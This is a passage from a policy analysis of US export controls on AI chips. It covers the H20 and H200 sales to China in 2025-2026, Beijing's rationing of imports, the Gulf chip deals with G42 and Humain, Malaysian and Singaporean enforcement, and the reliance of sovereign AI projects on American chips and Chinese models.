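In 2026, Nvidia's sales in China probably cost Huawei almost no immediate sales, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips for the customers it had. If one customer bought from Nvidia instead, Huawei could sell its chips to another. More Nvidia sales in China might even have freed up Huawei chips for its shelved plans to sell abroad, which advocates of exporting the American stack want to prevent.

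Washington changed its mind about these sales three times between April 2025 and January 2026, which ought to make a good natural experiment.

### The H20 goes off sale and on again

The H20, Nvidia's cut-down chip for China, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's. But its memory supplies data at 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100's.

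In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Miller & Chevalier list this among the few new AI restrictions in a quiet period for BIS. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made or ordered and could no longer sell.

The administration reversed itself in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding its best chips. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the H20 and its AMD equivalent in return for export licences. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export-control statute forbids charging for licence applications.

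By then Beijing had begun to discourage the purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track or disable it, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any. Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September told the largest companies to stop buying another of Nvidia's chips for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The US government's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

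The H20 was off sale for about three months, far too short a time to affect how many chips Chinese factories made. Chinese chipmakers were also already growing before the ban, when companies could still buy H20s freely. Cambricon, one of Huawei's domestic competitors, reported more than 40 times as much revenue in the first quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, though its sales had started from almost nothing.

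### What the January 2026 rule tests

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, so this was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales in July. Within a week, David Sacks said that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

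BIS put the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule allows case-by-case review only for chips below its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, so it has the same TPP of 15,832. Nvidia lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (must be below 6,500) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
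|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The H200 is about a quarter below the limit on each measure. AMD's chip is less than one percent below the TPP limit, so officials seem to have set that limit just above the chip's score.

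The performance test is easier to meet than the supply conditions. The exporter must also certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so the capacity condition could be difficult to certify honestly in a shortage, except for chips already made. That condition mentions factory capacity for processors but not high-bandwidth memory, which can be just as scarce.

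A volume cap also limits the total TPP of a product that an exporter can send to China to half of what it has shipped of that product to US customers. The 50,000 H200s in the Colossus fleet would allow Nvidia to send 25,000 to China. A new chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero because none would have been shipped to US customers. This stops Nvidia from designing another chip just under the export threshold, and the cap grows only if US customers keep buying the product.

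Buyers must describe their physical security and how they screen customers, and must prevent military and intelligence users from using the chips, including over the internet. If a buyer rents out the chips, its customers may not pass model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a start-up from publishing the weights of a model it trained on H200s rented from Alibaba. BIS would probably struggle to find out which chips the start-up had used.

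Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the country. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they cross the Pacific twice. The chips also pass through the United States so that the government can charge a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional objection to the 15 percent deal.

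The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. This makes it easier for Chinese companies to get the chips in China than in Malaysia, which is odd if the aim is to limit Chinese compute, unless Washington thinks a known buyer at a known address is easier to monitor.

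### Licences without deliveries

American officials approved far more chips than Chinese officials let in. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms had just received approval to buy Nvidia and AMD chips.

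In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable batches of Nvidia H200s, about 10,000 chips each, although the United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, says Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Regulators suggested keeping them in Hong Kong.

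Hong Kong is one of very few places that suit both governments. American export law treats it as part of China, so the January rule covers it, but it lies outside the mainland's customs border. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to power the chips that Beijing wants to keep there.

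By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, they would need about 840 megawatts to run, a third more than ByteDance planned to lease in all of Malaysia.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips doesn't fit Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to 25 October, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. That would pay for 600,000 chips only if they cost $4,000 each. At a more realistic $30,000 to $40,000, it would buy 60,000 to 80,000. Nvidia may have booked some sales to intermediaries elsewhere, or the stockpile may be smaller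 than reported. The lower estimate fits better with deliveries of about 10,000 chips each to several large internet companies.

Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Several explanations are possible. Beijing was still refusing large imports, the new rule on remote access had come out the day before, and Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the previous week. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that national security was making "major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

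In H100-equivalents, the main quantities compare like this:

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Allowances for ten companies at 100,000 chips each | 1,000,000 |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Most that Beijing was reportedly prepared to approve | under 200,000 |
| What $2.4 billion would buy | 60,000–80,000 |

The first figure is a rough maximum, because some approved companies may have had allowances smaller than 100,000. If China had taken all of those chips, they would have matched Huawei's annual output and had better memory. China probably took less than a tenth of them.

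The size of the ration also affects how quickly a company can train a model. A training run of 10^26 operations takes almost six months on 10,000 H200s running at a third of their theoretical speed, and two and a half weeks on 100,000.

### The case for selling

In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He valued that market at about $50 billion a year. He also often pointed out that around half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, so a company that lost China would lose many of the people who write software for its chips. Technopolis News quotes him as saying in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country".

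Sacks made the strategic argument that selling China a chip one generation behind the best would take customers from Huawei while keeping America ahead. This depends on lock-in, which takes years of steady sales to develop, and neither the H20 nor the H200 was on sale for long without the US or Chinese government interfering.

The fall in Nvidia's share that Huang cited, from 95 to 50 percent, shows that Chinese chipmakers gained ground while the controls were in force, but not how much they would have gained without the controls, given their government's determination to help them. Nvidia still led the Chinese market in 2025, so claims that it had lost the market entirely to Huawei were a little premature. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the H200 came too late to save Nvidia's position there.

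The financial part of the argument has become less convincing. In the quarter when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips, it reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier. The licensed sales made up about 2 percent of that revenue. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders that quarter, almost 12 times its revenue from the licensed sales. A company that can return that much cash is not cutting research for lack of Chinese customers. The Treasury's 25 percent tariff would have come to about $600 million if it applied to the full value of the licensed sales.

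Chinese customers would matter more in a slump, but *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August Nvidia was forecasting no data center revenue from them.

### The case against selling

Critics argue that because China is short of chips, even an old American chip is valuable to a Chinese developer. Ten allowances of 100,000 H200s would be two and a half to six times what Huawei makes this year, based on the Institute for Progress' low estimates of Huawei's output.

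They also expect, as Amodei does, that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it, and that chip sales will therefore give the United States no lasting influence.

Some critics object mainly to bargaining over export controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned them into "a bargaining chip". BIS had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. It had reportedly held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. A president who wants China to stay dependent on American chips has a reason to restrict CXMT, because Huawei needs CXMT's memory for its own chips.

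Less partisan observers give Meeks's complaint some support. Miller & Chevalier write that the administration increasingly used export controls for foreign policy, and no longer mainly for national security. In response to trade talks with China, BIS suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. When Trump met Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump over the talks, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

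### Which forecasts came true?

| Forecast | Made by | Record up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies will buy American chips if they can | Supporters of sales | True of the companies, but Beijing let in few chips |
| Sales will take business from Huawei | Supporters | No sign of it, and too few sales to tell |
| Losing China will weaken American chipmakers | Supporters | False so far |
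| China will build its own chips whatever America sells | Critics | Borne out |
| China will use American chips on top of its own | Critics | Borne out, on a small scale |
| Sales will greatly narrow the gap in compute | Critics | Untested, since few chips arrived |

The critics have the better record, though they too overestimated how eagerly Beijing would take the chips. Many of them treated the H200 decision as if a million chips were about to arrive, but Beijing itself blocked much of the supply they wanted the US to withhold.

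How Beijing rationed the chips is more revealing than how many it let in. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and should use Chinese processors first for inference. This policy uses American chips for training, where Huawei's are weakest, and reserves inference, which Huawei's chips do best, for Huawei. For Washington, this is close to the worst use of a sale, tolerable only because the numbers were small, since it relieves a Chinese bottleneck without taking customers from Huawei.

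Part of the argument for compute denial is that Beijing would push its companies onto domestic chips even when better American ones were on sale. Supporters lacked evidence for this until Beijing did so with the H20 in 2025 and again with the H200 in 2026, although this hurt its own AI companies considerably.

### Why Beijing's role makes the test hard to read

The forecast was about what Chinese buyers would choose, but they weren't free to choose. Prices and orders show that they still wanted Nvidia chips and had not happily moved to Huawei. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for one with Blackwell chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission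 from Washington, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

Programmers and data center managers get attached to Nvidia's products, as supporters of sales predict. But this lock-in gives Washington no influence over China if the Chinese government is willing to override it.

Beijing's refusal might also be a result of the earlier controls. After three years of bans and sudden reversals, a sensible Chinese planner would not rely on American chips even if Washington offered them without restrictions. If the United States had kept selling China slightly outdated chips since 2022, as under the old sliding scale, Beijing might have felt less urgency to replace them. The events of 2025 and 2026 can't rule this out, because China had already lost trust in the American supply. They do show that resuming sales doesn't restore that trust within a year.

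Beijing may instead have been bargaining. It could hope that leaving H200s in a warehouse would get it Blackwells, or concessions on something else. Lutnick's remark about addiction also gave it a reason to refuse out of pride. Any of these motives would explain the low imports in 2026, but a government that is bargaining will buy when the offer improves, while one that wants independence will keep refusing.

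### Congress moves to fix the policy in law

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying scarce chips. Senator Banks said Nvidia's lobbying cost $5 million. A year later the politics had changed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed from the congressional leadership, but neither chamber had yet voted on the final text.

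The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Negotiators softened the bill to let companies such as ASML still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

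The ban would change little at first for Blackwell chips, because BIS already reviews license applications for them with a presumption of denial. Its main effect would be to stop a president from allowing their sale as a concession in talks with Xi. H200 sales would remain legal, but Congress could object to them. The equipment bill may matter more for China's eventual independence, because if China can buy neither the chips nor the machines to make them, it will have to go without both for longer.

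In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing was blocking most H200 imports at the time, so its complaint makes more sense for the equipment than for the chips. The tracking bill could also strengthen the suspicions Chinese regulators raised about the H20, because chips would report their location to their American makers. This would make the chips harder to smuggle, but also make it easier for Beijing to reject them.

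Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December about Nvidia's exports to China, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*. The Commerce Department has already given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. Publishing the totals would clear up much of the confusion about how many chips Washington approved and how many were shipped.

### What would settle it

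The Hong Kong stockpile could provide the best test of whether selling chips to China holds Huawei back. If it really holds 600,000 chips and Beijing suddenly lets them in, China would gain the equivalent of about two thirds of Huawei's annual output within months. Supporters of sales should then expect Huawei's orders and prices to fall and its expansion to slow, while critics should expect it to keep selling everything it makes. Huawei could lose orders and still maintain its sales for a while by supplying customers on its waiting list, so the hourly rental price of its chips would be a better early sign of falling demand than the number sold.

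A smaller test is already possible in principle, because some companies received about 10,000 H200s in 2026 and others received none. If American chips displace Chinese ones, the companies that received them should have ordered fewer chips from Huawei than similar companies that didn't. Beijing chose the recipients and probably favoured the largest developers, so researchers would have to compare each company's orders before and after the delivery instead of comparing totals.

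Researchers could measure the longer-term effect through software, by tracking how many new Chinese models run first on Huawei's software and how many start on CUDA and are converted later. A steady move to Huawei's tools, even at companies with plenty of Nvidia chips, would mean that further sales couldn't keep China dependent. If those companies stayed with CUDA and only the ones without Nvidia chips moved, supporters of sales would have their first good evidence of displacement.

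## Do partner countries commit to American AI or hedge?

China's government has been turning away American chips that Chinese companies want, while most of America's partners want more chips than Washington has let them buy. Compute denial depends on these partners keeping chips away from Chinese companies, and technology-stack export depends on them buying American products and continuing to buy them.

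Buying American chips is weak evidence of commitment in 2026, because there are almost no other sellers. The concessions a country makes for access and the models it runs on the chips are stronger evidence.

### The Gulf deals so far

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi he attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest outside the United States. G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Huawei equipment for Nvidia chips, leads the project. A draft agreement would have let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies, according to Reuters reporting cited in Evertiq's *US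 to allow UAE to import millions of Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025).

The US granted licences slowly. In October 2025 Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported the first approvals, worth several billion dollars, for American customers such as Oracle. The National (2025) noted that G42 received none in that round. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy".

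| | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 chips |
| Licensed in November 2025 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Delivered or being installed | First batch by May 2026, number not announced | About 27,000, in phases from late 2026 |

Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 chips a few hours before it received permission to buy 6 percent of that number. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that Humain expects large-scale deployments only from mid-2027. In Abu Dhabi, the first 200 megawatts of the campus were due to start up in 2026, although the UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. At about two kilowatts per chip, G42's 35,000 GB300s would use around 70 megawatts, or about a third of the 200 megawatts.

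War has since complicated the plans. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named the Abu Dhabi site as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that officials now expect to spread the later phases around the country and may put some buildings underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 says work is going as planned. The attacks are a better reason than the one BIS gave for the AI Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States.

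### More than the AI Diffusion Rule allowed?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let G42, as a national validated end user, hold up to 5.06 billion TPP in the Emirates in 2027, or about 84,000 GB300s. The draft agreement offered G42 100,000 chips a year. If all were GB300s, three years' supply would total 18 billion TPP, which is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s and about three and a half times the rule's limit. That fits the estimate in Fortune (2025) that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what the rule permitted.

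The November 2025 licence for 35,000 GB300s was much closer to the terms of Biden's rule. At 60,000 TPP each, they come to 2.1 billion TPP, a third more than the rule's limit for the last quarter of 2025 but less than half its limit for 2027. The Trump administration had promised far more than Biden's rule, but for the first year and a half it licensed G42 to buy roughly what the rule would have allowed.

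The difference was greater for American companies. If they had taken all of the other 400,000 chips a year, the 7 percent ceiling on any one country would have required them to install 5.7 million chips a year worldwide, close to Nvidia's entire expected output of 5.9 million for 2026.

In July 2026 BIS dropped the quantity limits for favoured buyers. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, no longer need a licence for advanced AI chips, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Neither do G42, its subsidiary Core42, or eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the Emirates still need a licence unless BIS approves them. The change also covers some military equipment and satellites. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia,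 has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

### What the Emirates gave in return

The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025), "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US." In February 2026, G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centers.

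Under the July rule, the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, and the companies will have to apply again unless they have become American by then. Biden's rule did not require applicants to change nationality. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A sale would be a remarkable concession, because the Emirates' national security adviser controls G42.

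It is hard to judge how strict the security conditions are because the July rule, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, lists approved companies but not what they must do to protect the chips. The Commerce secretary decides all other applications case by case, weighing the applicant's record and consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. In *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, Al Otaiba (2026), the Emirati ambassador to Washington, describes his country's system as a "gold standard" overseen by both governments, but outsiders have little to check that description against. BIS does keep an export control officer in the UAE. It also says that approval doesn't override end-use controls, so the November limit on renting to Chinese companies should apply in Abu Dhabi as well.

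The Emirates may also have influenced the United States. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee say that Emirati-linked investors put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration, and that the administration has since taken at least ten actions that benefit the Emirates. The sequence doesn't prove that the investment bought the chips, and BIS gives other reasons, including Emirati help in the war against Iran. But a government that offers investment and military support has leverage too, so the deal isn't simply a case of the United States using chips to bring a reluctant partner into line.

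### Landlords with American tenants

Much of the computing in the Gulf is for foreign customers. Fifty of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest expansion are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first customer for Humain's much larger campus at Neom is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Humain is also building a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI.

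Microsoft owns and runs chips in the Emirates. In September 2025 it got licences for the equivalent of about 60,000 more A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. It uses its chips there to serve its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

This arrangement suits denial fairly well, since a data center full of American tenants has less room for Chinese ones. It is weaker evidence for technology-stack export, because lock-in requires local users. A Saudi data center owner earns rent from an American tenant, but the kingdom's own ministries and companies don't become dependent on American AI because a customer in California is using the building.

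The Emirates is further along in this respect. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported in November that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and investment funds. The emirate's government also has its own Oracle cloud region with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Southeast Asian governments have had less to offer Washington than the Gulf monarchies, and more to lose from policing Chinese customers.

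Singapore drew suspicion partly because nearly a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year came from customers billed there, which made it look as if many chips were being diverted through the city. The government replied that products delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, because multinational companies use their offices there to pay for goods that go elsewhere. But some of the suspicion was justified. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use servers that were then sent on to Malaysia. A minister put the value of the servers at about $390 million.

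Singapore's official position is that it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls but won't let companies use deception to evade them. This helps the US deny compute to China, but only to a limited extent. It covers a buyer who lies to Dell, but not a data center that openly rents chips to a Chinese company where American law allows it.

Malaysia went further on paper in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or tranship American AI chips. The permit is required only when a chip leaves Malaysia, so ByteDance could use chips there without one. ByteDance's planned leases alone would take up about 18 percent of the data center capacity that Malaysia expected to have by 2027. Malaysia loses almost nothing by stopping smugglers, but if it turned away its legal Chinese tenants, it would lose a large part of an industry it has spent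 years attracting.

Malaysia had also shown how sensitive it was to American pressure over Huawei. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry said the project was a private one.

In November 2026 both countries were put on the list of five that need licences anyway. Washington could fairly say that their measures had left the rental business untouched, but Malaysia's government must see it differently. It introduced a permit and backed away from Huawei, then got worse terms than before, while the Emirates got better ones. Malaysian-owned companies also bear most of the burden, since American-owned ones are exempt. This gives the government a reason to cooperate more, in the hope of an exemption like the Emirates', and a reason to look for suppliers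 who don't change their terms.

### Sovereign AI on American chips

Many governments are now funding their own AI capacity. CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI if a government puts substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data and ties the project to national strategic interests. The first edition of its index listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions in April 2026, according to consensusdrift's analysis, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The August update, which covers projects through the end of June, lists 184 in 67 countries.

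Most of these projects are small. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and that outside the ten largest spenders, few countries have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine money already spent with money politicians have only announced. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many such projects lack clear funding or technical expertise.

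The projects also rely heavily on the United States, the country they are supposed to reduce dependence on. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. More than three fifths of infrastructure and model projects name a foreign partner, and four fifths of those name an American one, so at least half of all infrastructure and model projects have American help. CNAS concludes that a national data center moves a country's dependence from one layer of the American stack to another.

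In South Korea, for example, a government-backed consortium led by SK Telecom built a model with 519 billion weights, partly to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models. It trained the model from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days. Korea can now run the model whatever an American AI company decides, but it will probably need Nvidia's chips again to train a much larger successor. One of the partners, Rebellions, designs Korean AI chips, which suggests that the consortium would also like an alternative to Nvidia.

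The same pattern holds in the Gulf, where Humain has added AMD as a supplier alongside Nvidia. AMD's systems went into service in Saudi Arabia in August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). This protects Humain against Nvidia's prices and delays, but not against US export restrictions, because Washington licenses both companies' chips.

### Do American chips bring American models?

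If the technology stack works as a package, countries that buy American chips should tend to run American models. So far the link looks weak.

American models lead among government projects. Of the 25 model projects in the index that disclose what they built on, 14 used Llama, Meta's open-weight family. But Llama had a head start, since Chinese models were largely absent before 2025. They now appear in projects in six countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen is in use in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, and that a Chinese developer helped build Kazakhstan's national model.

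Two of those countries are among the most eager to host American hardware. Singapore's national programme built earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on American models, but in November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen. In the Emirates, a government-funded university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, in September 2025 and served it on chips from Cerebras, an American company. G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment at the US government's request.

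"We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said in Washington in May 2026. That fairly describes the UAE's chip purchases, but the country also develops its own language models and exports them to markets that ChatGPT and its rivals serve poorly, according to the South China Morning Post. Peng Xiao has also presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, in EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. American chips in Abu Dhabi could therefore help an Emirati competitor to American AI companies, or serve a Chinese model to customers in Africa.

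These counts cover only a few dozen government projects, so they are a poor guide to what people use. A civil servant in Cairo may well use ChatGPT all day while the ministry's official model is based on Qwen. The index also doesn't weight projects by size. But the cases do show that selling chips doesn't determine which model runs on them. Price, language coverage and the freedom to modify the weights seem to matter more.

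### Huawei's missing exports

Huawei has sold almost no AI chips abroad, although export advocates have warned since 2022 that countries denied American chips would buy from it. In mid-2025 it reportedly offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910Bs to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but no resulting sales are known. Malaysia disavowed a deployment of 3,000 Huawei units, and Huawei has since shelved its plan for worldwide sales.

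Even selling 5,000 of the better 910Cs would have provided only as much computing power as 3,800 H100s. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington licensed for G42 provide as much as about 87,500 H100s, counting each GB300 as two and a half H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. The warning about Huawei has been wrong about chip sales since 2022, but it may prove right about the late 2020s if Chinese factories overcome their memory shortage.

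The shortage also means that countries can't yet hedge with Chinese hardware, but they can hedge with Chinese models, which don't have to be manufactured. The Chinese share has grown in models.

### Leverage or a lesson in diversifying

This evidence can be read as showing that conditional access works. G42 gave up Huawei, accepted American monitoring and is considering American owners, all because it needed chips that only Washington could approve. Malaysia retreated from a Huawei project within a day. No partner has yet bought Chinese AI chips in significant quantities. On this view, keeping future access uncertain is part of the policy, because a partner with a permanent licence has less reason to keep its promises.

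The other reading is that buyers prepare to lose access when they know it can be withdrawn. About 40 percent of the model projects in the index are now trained from scratch, the highest share so far, and CNAS says more governments are choosing this because they fear being cut off by foreign providers. Chatham House finds that mistrust of American cloud companies and data law is pushing middle powers towards domestic computing and open-source models. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw its best models worldwide gave them a concrete example of losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to adopt several layers of protection, including negotiated guarantees of access, the ability to run models domestically, open-weight alternatives and computing shared among neighbours.

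Muhaj and Kennedy accept that the United States should restrict some technology but want it to treat predictability as "strategic capital". The Emirati deal is quickly eroding that predictability. Its terms went from a promise of 500,000 chips a year to no licences for G42, then to 35,000 chips, then to unlimited chips for nine months.

The two readings are partly compatible because they describe different layers of the stack. Washington has strong leverage over chips as long as no one else makes enough of them. It has much less over models, because governments can quickly download a substitute. Each time Washington uses its leverage over chips, it gives partners a reason to choose non-American models. CNAS goes further and argues that full adoption of the American stack abroad is "neither realistic nor wise" as a goal, since even close allies won't accept that much dependence.

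The share of projects in the index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 percent in the April edition to 37 percent in the August update, which suggests hedging but does not prove it. Some of these projects may have foreign suppliers they did not name, and a country that trains a small model for its own language may be motivated more by the language than by concerns about Washington. The data also stop at the end of June 2026, too early to show much response to the Anthropic order and well before the November licences.

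### Signs to watch

The next test is G42's April 2027 deadline. If G42 becomes an American company and the Emirates then moves its government's model projects onto American foundations, the leverage interpretation will look strong. If G42 sells the stake while the state puts new money into Qwen-based models or non-American chips, the Emirates will have made concessions for access and still hedged. Hancock quotes Sam Winter-Levy as expecting Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts after Jensen Huang's departure but focus more on compliance, so a slowdown in deliveries alone wouldn't mean that the Emirates had changed course.

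Southeast Asia offers something closer to an experiment, because Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia now need licences for chips while the Philippines, which also has a sovereign AI project, does not. If unreliable access drives diversification, government projects in the first three countries should turn to Chinese models or non-American chips faster than Philippine ones over the next two years. If the licences work as leverage, the three should tighten their checks on Chinese tenants and ask for exemptions. Researchers would have to account for BIS choosing the licensed countries partly because they already did so much business with Chinese companies.

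Current orders for American chips can't show that partners are locked in, because Huawei has nothing to sell them. The hardest test of commitment could come around 2030, when the machines now going into Abu Dhabi and Johor will need replacing. If Huawei or a third supplier can offer adequate chips by then and most partners still reorder from America, export advocates will have good evidence of lock-in.

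## Can a general-purpose technology be kept from spreading?

Governments that can't buy Chinese chips have been downloading Chinese models. Because one layer of AI, such as chips, can be scarce while another, such as models, is free, a government's chances of keeping AI from spreading depend on which layer it tries to control and for how long.

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful nonproliferation. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have one. Six conditions go a long way towards explaining why:

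1. The weapon needs an input that is hard to make. Enriching uranium takes years, a large plant and unusual equipment.
2. Few suppliers sell the equipment, and they broadly agree on whom to refuse.
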